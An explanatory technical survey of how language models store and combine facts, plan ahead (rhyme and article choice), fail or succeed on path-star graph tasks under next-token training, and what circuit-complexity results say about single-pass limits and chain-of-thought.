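Swapping the two names in "A is B" does not always give a valid inference, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. For example, "A poodle is a dog" does not imply that a dog is a poodle. The usual summary, that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", therefore needs care, and a fair test has to use the correct inverse relation.

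Other training objectives can reduce the problem. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied methods that hide tokens and train the network to fill them in. The networks could answer reversed questions only if training made them predict the entity that came first in the original statement. Probes and distances between hidden states suggested that the networks stored the two directions as separate entries rather than as a single representation of the fact, even though their answers had improved.

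### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

A model can still combine stored facts within one forward pass. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify Texas and then its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

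Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks out of 30 million features, units that often respond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features contributed to the answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to make the model more likely to output "Austin".

The researchers found this path in the substitute model, so they tested it in the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. The researchers also replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model then answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still said "Dallas". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step affects the answer. The tracing also revealed a shortcut, so the model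 uses both two-step reasoning and a more direct association for the same question.

It is unclear how common such steps are. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases, which also include planning a rhyme and adding two-digit numbers, are among the successes. Even in these cases, the method captures only a small fraction of what the model does and does not explain why attention heads attend where they do.

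### Tracing answers to training documents

In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on two language models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. The models had 7 and 35 billion parameters. The researchers used influence functions, which estimate how much an answer's probability would change if a given document had more or less weight in training.

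The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions. They rarely contained the answers to the mathematical problems, but many showed how to solve that kind of problem, in worked examples or code. The same documents also tended to influence the models' answers to problems of the same type with different numbers, which suggests that the models had learned a procedure. However, influence functions are approximations, and the five million documents were a small sample of the training data, so other documents may have contained the answers.

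### Why it is a matter of degree and domain

A network can both learn statistics and model the world, because a model of the process that generates the tokens can be the best way to compute their statistics. The Othello network, for example, uses its representation of the board to predict the next token. Networks differ in how much of the process they represent, how accurately they represent it, and how reliably they use that representation.

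A single network can do better on one of these than on another. Beckmann and colleagues found that the shortest-route taxi model represents the direction of the destination fairly well, although its map is poor. When they edited the direction it represented, the taxi followed the new one with a typical error of 26 degrees, compared with 18 for the random-walk model. They also tracked a smaller random-walk model through training. It developed legal moves and direction before precise location, so at an intermediate stage it had part of a world model.

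Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that language models learn causal structure much as experimenters do, by comparing cases in which some circumstances change and others stay the same. This requires training data in which the relevant circumstances vary, which would explain why the domain matters. His argument is philosophical, but it fits the taxi results, because random walks show many ways of continuing from the same corner while shortest routes show very few. It also fits the reversal curse, since a fact that always appears in one order gives the model no practice in the other.

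A large language model trains on text from thousands of domains, and the text reveals more about the underlying processes in some domains than in others. The model may represent a popular board game accurately but rely on shortcuts for planetary forces. What it represents in one domain does not reliably indicate what it represents in another, so such claims have to be tested separately for each domain.

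## Planning ahead while writing one token at a time

People who write a rhyming couplet often choose the final rhyme before the words that lead up to it. A language model has to output those words first, but its hidden states could already contain a likely rhyme, and each new word could depend on it. Next-token training scores one token at each position, but this does not rule out a network learning to prepare further ahead.

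### How later tokens shape earlier states

Training does give a network such a reason, because attention connects the positions. When a model predicts the last word of a couplet, its attention heads draw on hidden states from earlier in the text. Training then follows the same connections backwards and adjusts the weights so that those earlier states would have been more useful. Let Lⱼ be the loss on the prediction made at position j, and let θᵢ be the weights as the network uses them at position i. The gradient of the total loss is

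∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂Lⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i, while the terms with j > i change what the network computes at position i to improve later predictions.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two ways an earlier state can come to help a later prediction. In "pre-caching", the network computes something that is useless for the next token because a later position will need it. In "breadcrumbs", the network computes only what helps with the next token, and that information also happens to help later. To measure the difference, they trained "myopic" networks without the gradient terms that carry the loss at a later position j back to the computation at position i, so these networks cannot learn to pre-cache.

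They first used an artificial task in which each position holds a random number x. The right answer is usually x, but at a few random positions it is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network can do this well only if it computes sin(10x) at every position in advance, even though that value doesn't help with the current answer. The normally trained network did this even when only 1% of positions required the sum and about 90% of the computed values were never needed. Its scaled loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

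On ordinary text, myopic training did much less harm. A 124-million-parameter network with GPT-2's design reached a loss of 3.28 nats with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions at all reached 5.33, so the myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of context. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation for small models, although Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching became more important as model size increased in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

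*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a larger difference in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 nats after normal training and 3.29 after myopic training. Their myopic method also stops later losses from adjusting the matrices that produce earlier keys and values, which may explain part of the gap. Probes recovered parts of speech about equally well from both kinds of model, so simple grammar does not seem to need pre-caching. An induction circuit does need it, because the circuit's record of the preceding token often helps only at a later position. Myopic two-layer networks could not learn a task that required a similar circuit.

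Earlier states can also gain information because the network uses the same weights at every position. If a feature helps predict the next token at one position, the network will tend to compute it at other positions too. Rofin and colleagues used this to explain why Othello networks represent some squares better than others. The loss on the next move trains the network to represent the squares that affect which moves are legal. It learns the remaining squares less reliably, through later moves and shared weights.

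### What counts as a plan

Pre-caching shows that a network can prepare for later tokens, but storing the fact that a subject is plural is hardly planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning. One example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model continues with "an accountant".

- Forward planning: before the model writes "accountant", it has an internal representation of that word, and this representation causes it to write the word later.
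- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write words that lead up to "accountant", in this case "an" instead of "a".

The next-token loss rewards backward planning here. Leaving out adjectives and other continuations, the best probability for "an" is the total probability of the nouns that require it:

p("an") = Σ p(noun), over nouns that begin with a vowel sound

Suppose a model assigns "accountant" a probability of 0.9 and "bookkeeper" 0.1. It should then give "an" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11 nats when "an" comes next. A model that used only the 15% frequency of "an" after such phrases would have a loss of 1.90 nats. Similarly, if a poet chose the words of a line in a couplet to lead to "rabbit", a model can predict those words better by anticipating "rabbit".

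Being able to read a later word from a hidden state does not establish either condition. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but the task does not require planning. A model could also plan forward without planning backward. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", but it would write "is" next even if it did not.

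Some of the literature uses a looser standard for planning. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, cites probes that predict two or three tokens ahead from the middle layers of GPT-J as proof of implicit multi-step plans. But these probes may work because the information that helps the model predict the next token also helps predict later ones. Rofin and colleagues found evidence for this in Gemma 2. They removed features one at a time and measured whether the next prediction or later ones changed more. The features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less than others to reading future tokens from the hidden states.

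Hanna and Ameisen intervened on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Features for the planned noun were active before the models wrote the article. Suppressing these features made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activity by five made it much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which had some of the mechanism but often got the article wrong.

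The model might be treating "an accountant" as a single expression instead of planning ahead. That is less plausible for another of the paper's tasks, where "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is 1" and not "are 1". Models smaller than 14 billion parameters could often work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb, so they wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

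### "Rabbit" at the line break

The clearest example of planning over a longer distance comes from Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the end of the line and then choose a word that fit both the rhyme and the subject. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", by activating features that are active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Both the final word and the wording that led to it changed, so the example meets both conditions for latent planning.

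They then suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", repeating this at each token in turn. The intervention affected the final word only when they applied it at the line break. In a sample of 25 other poems, they added a feature for either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended the line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. For example, a poem about moonlight ended with "the path of a lone white rabbit".

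The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may have written the others without planning, or their method may have missed the features. These results come from one model whose weights are not public, so other researchers had to use open models to test how common such planning is.

### Do open models plan their rhymes?

One simple test is to change the model's representation of the rhyme and see what it writes. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states at the last word of many first lines with one rhyme, such as "-ing", and did the same for another rhyme, such as "-ight". They then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages to the hidden state at the last word of a new poem's first line. Gemma 2 9B originally followed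 "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but after the change it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

This kind of intervention changed the rhyme in all 23 models, but that result alone is weak evidence of planning. The intervention resembles replacing "wing" with "night" in the prompt, so a model that attended to the first line only when generating the last word of the second would also produce the new rhyme.

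Maar and colleagues therefore tested whether the rest of the second line prepares for the rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. If the model had written "bathed in a golden" to reach "light", a word ending in "-ight" should be likely even without the first line. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. When the researchers had steered the second line towards a new rhyme, the models produced that rhyme about as often as they had the original ones. The researchers also changed planned nouns in answers to questions, and the choice between "a" and "an" shifted in every model.

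Hanna and Ameisen found much less backward planning in Qwen-3's couplets. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for one rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60% for the largest. But when the researchers kept steering towards the new rhyme, the second line written under steering made that rhyme no more likely than the original second line did.

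In the larger Qwen-3 models, features that signal the end of a line is near usually became active late in the second line. Attention then carried over information about the sound of the first line's last word. In a few couplets, the models also had features for a specific upcoming word. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features in ordinary stories, models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word, such as "in the night". This backward planning covered only two or three words rather than a whole line.

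Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as evidence of planning only if it represented the later word and suppressing it changed the next token, at least one token in between, and the later word itself. No feature met these conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word, so the model seems to have combined the rhyme and the subject when it reached the end of the line.

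The same model did plan in some programming tasks. When asked to arrange digits into the largest possible number, it began its code with "digits" because it was about to sort them. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed a feature for "sort" just before "digits", the program began differently, never sorted the digits and failed its tests. The model planned in some places and improvised in others, even within a single program. The base version also planned, but less successfully, so instruction tuning seems to have improved an ability that next-token training had already produced.

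### Where the rhyme is stored

A model might store the planned rhyme at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, or keep attending to the last word of the first line. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) investigates these possibilities in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

Probes could often predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, and did so better in larger models. But in general text, probes trained to predict a token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Ma and Rui then replaced the hidden states of every layer at one position with those from a poem with a different rhyme. At the line break, the swap produced the other rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but no more than 7% of the time in any other model. At the last word of the first line, the swap worked in almost every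 model above about 3 billion parameters.

In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moves from the last word of the line to the line break at around layer 30. Until then, changing the model's state at the last word redirects the rhyme, but afterward the change has to be made at the line break. Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads. Replacing the outputs of all five together had about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at the line break in the most effective single layer, although replacing any one head's output had no measurable effect.

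Maar and colleagues also found that changing the line break had a pronounced effect in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Throughout the second line, two heads in Gemma 2 9B attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they affect the output mostly near the end. In four couplets, copying those two heads' outputs from a steered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect.

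| Study | Models | Could an earlier change alter the rhyme? | Did the words on the way prepare for it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | yes, at the line break | yes, in the published examples |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | yes, at the last word in all; at the line break mainly in two | yes, more than chance in all |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion parameters | yes, in the larger models | little, and only over short phrases |
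| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | yes, at the last word in most; at the line break in one | not measured |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | no | no |

Separating these questions resolves much of the disagreement. Ma and Rui's negative result concerns the line break. A model can attend to the last word of the first line instead and still choose "golden" because "light" would fit, so their result does not rule out backward planning in Llama or Qwen.

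Maar and colleagues studied the same model family as Hanna and Ameisen, so their disagreement over Qwen-3 is more direct. Their tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, which could hide a modest contribution from the words before it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the second line could favour the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen also had to identify rhyme features individually and knew that their rule missed many, while Maar and colleagues used an average difference between hidden states, which doesn't require identifying features.

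The most likely explanation is that many open models adjust a few words to suit a coming rhyme, but few models of these sizes plan a whole line from its beginning. The result for one-billion-parameter models depends on counting small shifts in probability as planning. A much larger model may fail Nainani and colleagues' stricter standard, which requires a single representation whose removal changes both the rhyme and the words leading to it. These results don't set a limit for today's largest models, which are more capable than any in the table.

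### A path that next-token training fails to find

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a simple task to show that next-token training can fail to produce planning even when planning would lower the loss. The task uses a path-star graph, in which several paths lead outwards from one central point and never meet again. The model receives all the links in random order, along with the centre and the end of one path, and has to write out that path.

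Here is a small version, adapted from an example in Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. The links are

12→6, 38→58, 29→25, 59→2, 26→47, 29→17, 6→59, 47→9, 25→26, 58→34, 17→38, 29→12

and the task is to go from 29 to 2. Three links leave 29, and nothing in them shows which is right. The easiest method is to work backwards: 2 comes from 59, 59 from 6, 6 from 12, and 12 from 29. The answer is therefore 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. The model has to find the whole path internally before it can write 12.

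Teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier tokens during training, which makes most of this work unnecessary:

| Text the model sees after the links | Correct next token | Simplest way to predict it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 | 12 | trace the path back from 2 |
| 29, 12 | 6 | look up the link that starts at 12 |
| 29, 12, 6 | 59 | look up the link that starts at 6 |
| 29, 12, 6, 59 | 2 | look up the link that starts at 59 |

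Looking up a link is close to what an induction head does, and the network learns it quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. After that, the last three tokens have almost no loss, so only the first token still provides a training signal for tracing a path backwards. A network that guesses the first token has a loss of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, on that token and an average loss of 0.27 nats over all four.

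At test time, such a network picks one of the three paths at random and follows it perfectly, so it reaches the right end a third of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan found this kind of failure in transformers and in Mamba, on new graphs of the same size and shape as those in training. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports the same chance-level performance on graphs of several sizes. The network memorises the first step for the training graphs and cannot work it out for new ones.

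This failure differs from errors that build up as a model continues its own text, because the model never learned the correct next-token probabilities. A program that checked the model's steps and tried again therefore could not recover a plan from it. The chain rule does not solve the problem either, because it does not guarantee that training will find the right probabilities.

### When models do learn such graphs

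Bachmann and Nagarajan suggested that the same failure could affect tasks such as writing stories, but they did not test this. Frydenlund calls that conjecture and their broader claim about next-token training "unfounded, or at least extremely limited", because small changes make the task learnable with standard methods.

One change is to hide some of the answer's earlier tokens during training. Suppose the model must predict 6 but cannot see 12. It can no longer look up the link that starts at 12, so it traces the path backwards from 2 to 59 to 6. This takes the same steps as the full problem but stops one link earlier. Frydenlund argues that the original task is hard mainly because the network isn't trained on such shorter versions, and that blocking the shortcut isn't strictly necessary. His small transformers also learned some graphs when the links of each path appeared in order, mixed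 with links from other paths. His earlier paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, had shown that altered versions of the task are learnable with teacher forcing.

These changes worked less often as graphs grew. Frydenlund used graphs with up to five paths of up to 15 points each, and the hardest cases usually failed. His results therefore refute the claim that next-token training cannot teach this kind of lookahead, but they don't show that it does so reliably.

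Other changes to the graph have similar effects. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) uses a binary tree in which the points already shown do not reveal the next one. A model trained on next-token prediction then begins to learn to plan, although training it to predict several future tokens still works better. In the study of geometric memory, a model first memorises the links of one fixed graph in its weights instead of reading them from the prompt. It can then find paths that next-token training fails to teach it to find when the links are in the prompt.

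The amount of data also affects the outcome. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) points out that some studies generate new graphs for every training step, while the original study used a fixed set of 200,000 with labels drawn from 100 numbers. The fixed set is harder because a network can memorise more of it. Two success rates for "the path-star task" may therefore come from quite different problems.

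Planning is probably easier to learn from ordinary text than from these graphs. Ordinary text contains short and long versions of many problems, and the words before a rhyme often contain clues to it. But teacher forcing can still weaken the incentive to plan. Hanna and Ameisen note that when a model fails to predict "an", training supplies "an" anyway, and the model can then easily predict "accountant". They suggest that training a model on its own output, where it has to continue from its bad choices, may encourage planning more.

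### Objectives that look further ahead

Multi-token prediction asks the network to predict several future tokens from the same position. For k tokens, the loss at position t is

Lₜ = −Σ ln qⱼ(xₜ₊ⱼ | x₁, …, xₜ), for j = 1 to k

where qⱼ is the network's prediction for the token j places ahead. In the small graph, the state at 29 now has to predict 12, 6, 59 and 2 together. The end point, 2, is in the question. Predicting 59 takes one backward step, 6 takes two and 12 takes three. The network thus gets easier versions of the search on the way to the full one, which fits Frydenlund's explanation.

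Bachmann and Nagarajan tried a more extreme form, "teacherless" training, which replaces the whole answer in the input with dummy tokens, so the network must predict every answer token from the question alone. This solved the task in some settings but not all. Another remedy is training on the answer in reverse. The network can then find each next number in the sequence 2, 59, 6, 12, 29 by looking up one link, because only one link leads to each point on a path. But the developer has to know in advance which order makes a task easy.

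*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* presents a method that trains a network to predict its own next hidden state as well as the next token. This encourages the current state to include information needed for later predictions. The method did better on the fixed set of graphs, a result its developers consider suggestive but not conclusive.

Diffusion language models drop the left-to-right order. In the common masked form, training hides random tokens and the network learns to fill them in from the text on both sides. To write, it starts with a fully masked answer and fills it in over several passes. On the small graph, it could fill in 59 first, then 6, then 12. Training also hides many of the earlier tokens that make the shortcut possible, much as Frydenlund's masking does. This makes the failure on path-star graphs less likely, but a model may still not learn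 a good order for an unfamiliar problem.

Choosing a rhyme or a plot twist differs from finding a path because many answers are acceptable. In 2025, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and three colleagues studied this kind of problem using small artificial tasks meant to resemble wordplay or inventing a puzzle. In these tasks, the model has to work out a hidden connection before it writes the first word. In Rofin and colleagues' summary of the study, models trained on next-token prediction lacked creativity, and multi-token training reduced the problem. Diffusion models also produced more varied and original answers. The tasks were deliberately simple, so it remains uncertain how large the benefit would be for stories or research ideas.

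Next-token prediction can be combined with objectives that look further ahead. DeepSeek trained its V3 model (2024) to predict both the next token and the one after it at each position, and the finished model could still write one token at a time. Fixing planning problems caused by the training objective therefore does not require giving up token-by-token writing.

### Tests of explicit planning

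A model can also write its plan down, which makes the plan easy to check. In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published PlanBench, a set of planning tests. In its best-known test, Blocksworld, the model reads how some blocks are stacked and must list the moves that turn them into a given arrangement. Each move can shift only one block, which must have nothing on top of it. A program checks every move. GPT-4 solved about a third of these problems.

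A second version replaces words such as "stack" and "pick up" with unrelated ones but keeps the rules the same. An ordinary planning program solves both versions equally well. In tests that Valmeekam and Kambhampati reported in September 2024, the best standard language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the normal problems, but no standard model solved more than about 5% of the renamed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the normal problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. It solved about 24% of normal problems that needed 20 to 40 moves.

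By 2025, the gap between language models and planning programs had narrowed further. Augusto Corrêa and colleagues tested GPT-5 on newly generated tasks from a planning competition, and it solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Renaming still lowered its score, but by less than it had lowered earlier models' scores. Developers have since released several stronger generations, so the failures of 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence of what language models can do now.

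Kambhampati also makes an argument that does not depend on scores. According to Maar and colleagues, he argues that a system that takes the same time to produce every token cannot do principled reasoning on its own, since some problems need far more computation than others. They reply that models can still use simpler, heuristic planning, as people do when they speak. Kambhampati's argument counts against finding a 40-move plan in the single forward pass that produces its first move. It is much weaker against anticipating "rabbit" a few words early. o1-preview did not have to find its plans in one pass, because it wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning before its first move.

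## The limits of a single pass, and what written steps add

A transformer with 80 layers runs the same 80 layers for every token, whether the user wants the sum of two and two or a 40-move plan. Each layer can only use what the layers below it have computed, so a harder question does not get a longer chain of dependent steps. Writing intermediate steps lengthens the chain, because the model feeds each written token back into the first layer.

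### Five cups and a list of swaps

Five cups stand in the order A B C D E, and the prompt lists swaps by position: 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 3. The order becomes B A C D E, then B E C D A, then C E B D A. Storing the current order is easy because only 120 are possible, but working it out is difficult because each swap acts on the result of the one before, and the list can be any length.

A single pass can follow a list of swaps with fewer layers than there are swaps. Two neighbouring swaps combine into one rearrangement of the five positions, and two rearrangements combine into another. After one round of combining, the state at each swap can hold the joint effect of the last two swaps. After two rounds it can hold the effect of the last four, and after ten rounds the last 1,024. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that transformers can track such processes if the number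 of layers grows with the logarithm of the length. A network with several dozen layers could therefore, in principle, follow very long lists. But a trained model's depth is fixed, so unless some better shortcut exists, it will fail on a long enough list.

If the model writes down the order after each swap, then for each swap it only has to find the last order it wrote and the next swap, and exchange two letters. This takes no more layers for the thousandth swap than for the first.

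### TC0 and NC1

Computer scientists make the idea of limited depth precise with circuits, networks of simple gates that each output 0 or 1. Two classes of problems matter here:

- TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. A gate may read any number of wires and report whether most of them carry a 1.
- NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate reads at most two wires, but the number of layers may grow in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input.

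In both classes, the number of gates may grow only polynomially, for example like n² or n³. The doubling method for the cups fits NC1. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because a shallow tree of small gates can replace each majority gate. Most researchers believe that some problems in NC1 are not in TC0, but nobody has proved it.

In the 1980s, David Barrington showed that the five-cup problem is among the hardest in NC1, so a TC0 solution to it would yield one for every other problem in the class. The four-cup problem is easier because its shuffles break down into stages that require only counting and taking remainders, which TC0 circuits can do.

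William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one pass through a transformer of fixed depth can compute only what TC0 circuits can. Attention takes weighted averages over all positions, and majority gates can do the necessary sums and divisions in a fixed number of layers. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have about log n bits for an input of n tokens. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer can track five cups through lists of swaps of every length in one pass.

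### How many written steps are enough?

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of steps it writes. If the number of steps is proportional to the input length n, a transformer can track any process with finitely many states, including the cups. If it can be any polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Both constructions slightly change how the network rescales its hidden states.

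About log n written steps are too few to take a transformer beyond TC0. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves this with a TC0 circuit that tries every possible chain of thought. With two possible tokens and log₂ n steps, for example, there are only n chains. The circuit checks them all in parallel, keeps the one in which every token is what the transformer would have written, and reads off its answer.

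Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer of fixed depth can use T written steps to compute anything a circuit with T gates can, roughly by writing one gate's value at each step. They also trained small transformers on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, such as combining permutations. Written steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in networks with few layers.

In 2023, Guhao Feng and colleagues showed that a transformer of constant size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations by writing out a derivation like one in a textbook. If the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer of fixed depth that gives the answers directly would need a size that grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. In their experiments, transformers failed to learn to give the answers directly, but they learned from worked examples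 to write correct solutions.

Many short attempts cannot always replace a long one. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes problems about whether two points in a graph are connected, where it can take exponentially many short chains of thought, combined by a vote, to match one long chain.

### Which limits depend on a conjecture

In autumn 2026, researchers and AI models settled many conjectures in complexity theory, and several widely believed ones turned out to be false. The separation of TC0 from NC1 does not seem to have been settled. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), from November, still states it as an assumption. Aaronson (2026) noted in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* that October's results did not even include NEXP ⊄ P/poly, a much-studied statement about what polynomial-size circuits cannot do. A proof in November established that VP ≠ VNP,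 which concerns circuits that add and multiply. According to Lance Fortnow, whose blog posts appear with *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), this proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

Mathematicians have proved only weak limits for circuits of this kind. A majority-gate circuit with d layers needs at least about n^(1 + 2.41^−d) wires to decide whether a list of n bits contains an odd number of ones. With ten layers, the exponent is 1.00015.

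Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) avoided relying on the conjecture by using a different task. The model is given several lookup tables in its prompt and must look up a starting item in the first table, then look up each result in the next table. They proved that a transformer with L layers cannot do L such lookups in sequence unless the length of its hidden states grows as a power of the prompt length n. Adding one layer makes the task exponentially easier, and on one of their tasks, so does writing out steps. However, the exponent of n shrinks quickly as L increases, so the theorem sets no practical limit for a model with dozens of layers.

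| Claim about a transformer of fixed depth | What it rests on |
| --- | --- |
| One pass, or about log n written steps, stays within TC0 | proof |
| One written order per swap is enough for the five cups | proof |
| Polynomially many written steps give exactly P | proof |
| L layers cannot do L lookups in sequence with short hidden states | proof |
| One pass cannot follow five cups through lists of every length | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
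| One pass cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| One pass cannot always tell whether two points in a graph are connected | TC0 ≠ NC1 is enough |

The proofs also depend on how they idealise the network. *LED* (2026) reports that if the network's numbers have a constant number of bits, one pass falls within AC0, a class of circuits without majority gates. AC0 circuits provably cannot tell whether the number of swaps was odd or even, so under this idealisation the limit on tracking cups does not depend on a conjecture. But AC0 circuits also cannot decide whether most symbols in a list are ones, which small transformers learn to do.

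A version of Kambhampati's argument about spending the same time on every token holds without any unproven conjecture. One pass through a transformer of a given size takes roughly n² operations on n tokens, apart from small factors. A theorem from 1965 shows that some problems in P take more time than that on any computer. A transformer can solve these problems if it writes enough steps. Writing therefore adds power in general, though this doesn't establish that the cups problem requires it.

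### What training finds

Proving that a transformer can do a task shows only that suitable weights exist. In 2024, Yuntian Deng and colleagues showed that training can fail to find such weights, using the smallest version of GPT-2. With ordinary training on questions and answers, it could not learn to multiply numbers of more than four digits. They then trained it on worked solutions and removed the steps a few at a time. The final network multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy and no written steps. One pass was therefore enough for this task, but the network had not learned the method from answers alone.

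*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) tested seven theories of what transformers can do against what small transformers learned. None explained all the results. Predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy, since a prediction of ease may rest only on a solution that someone designed by hand, rather than one a transformer learned. Even a correct prediction of failure can have the wrong explanation. On parity, the networks could not fit their own training data, which suggests a problem with training. Some predictions of failure were wrong. One theory leaves out attention that depends on content, so it predicts that following a chain of repeated tokens is hard, but small transformers learned to do this, even on inputs longer than those in training.

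*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts problems like the cups by the kind of change involved, using computer code as an illustration:

| Kind of change | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Set a value once | let x = 4 |
| Overwrite a value | x = 4, later x = 2 |
| Update a value from itself | x = x + 5 |
| Copy or swap between variables | swap x and y |

An idealised transformer can handle the first three kinds in one pass at any length. The fourth kind includes the five cups. Transformers trained from scratch, however, did not extend even the first kind to sequences longer than those they trained on, and they failed to learn the fourth at the lengths they trained on. Proprietary Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two kinds. Their scores on the other two fell as sequences got longer, to near zero on the hardest problems in a benchmark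 with sequences of up to 64,000 changes. The depth limit cannot explain the failures on x = x + 5, because a fixed number of layers is enough for those problems.

Next-token prediction does not cause the limit either. Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, is a layer that updates a table at every token, so its chain of dependent steps grows with the text. A suitable version can follow five cups through a list of any length in one pass. Networks with such layers also learned more of the benchmark than transformers did, although what they learned on the fourth kind of problem carried over only partly to longer sequences. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves that combining these layers with attention can reduce the number of written steps a task requires, though its hybrid uses a modified form of attention.

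### Chaining facts that seldom occur together

Written steps can also help when depth is no obstacle. Suppose some texts mention which river a town stands on, and others mention which rivers flood in spring, but no text mentions a particular small town together with floods. A model asked directly whether the town floods has had no practice with that pair of facts, and may fall back on how often towns flood in general. If it writes the name of the river first, it has had practice with both predictions:

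p(floods | town) = Σ p(floods | river) · p(river | town)

If the town is on the Tey with probability 0.9, the Tey floods with probability 0.8, and any other river floods with probability 0.1, then the probability that the town's river floods is 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.73. The written step adds no new information, since the model produced it, but it replaces one unfamiliar prediction with two familiar ones.

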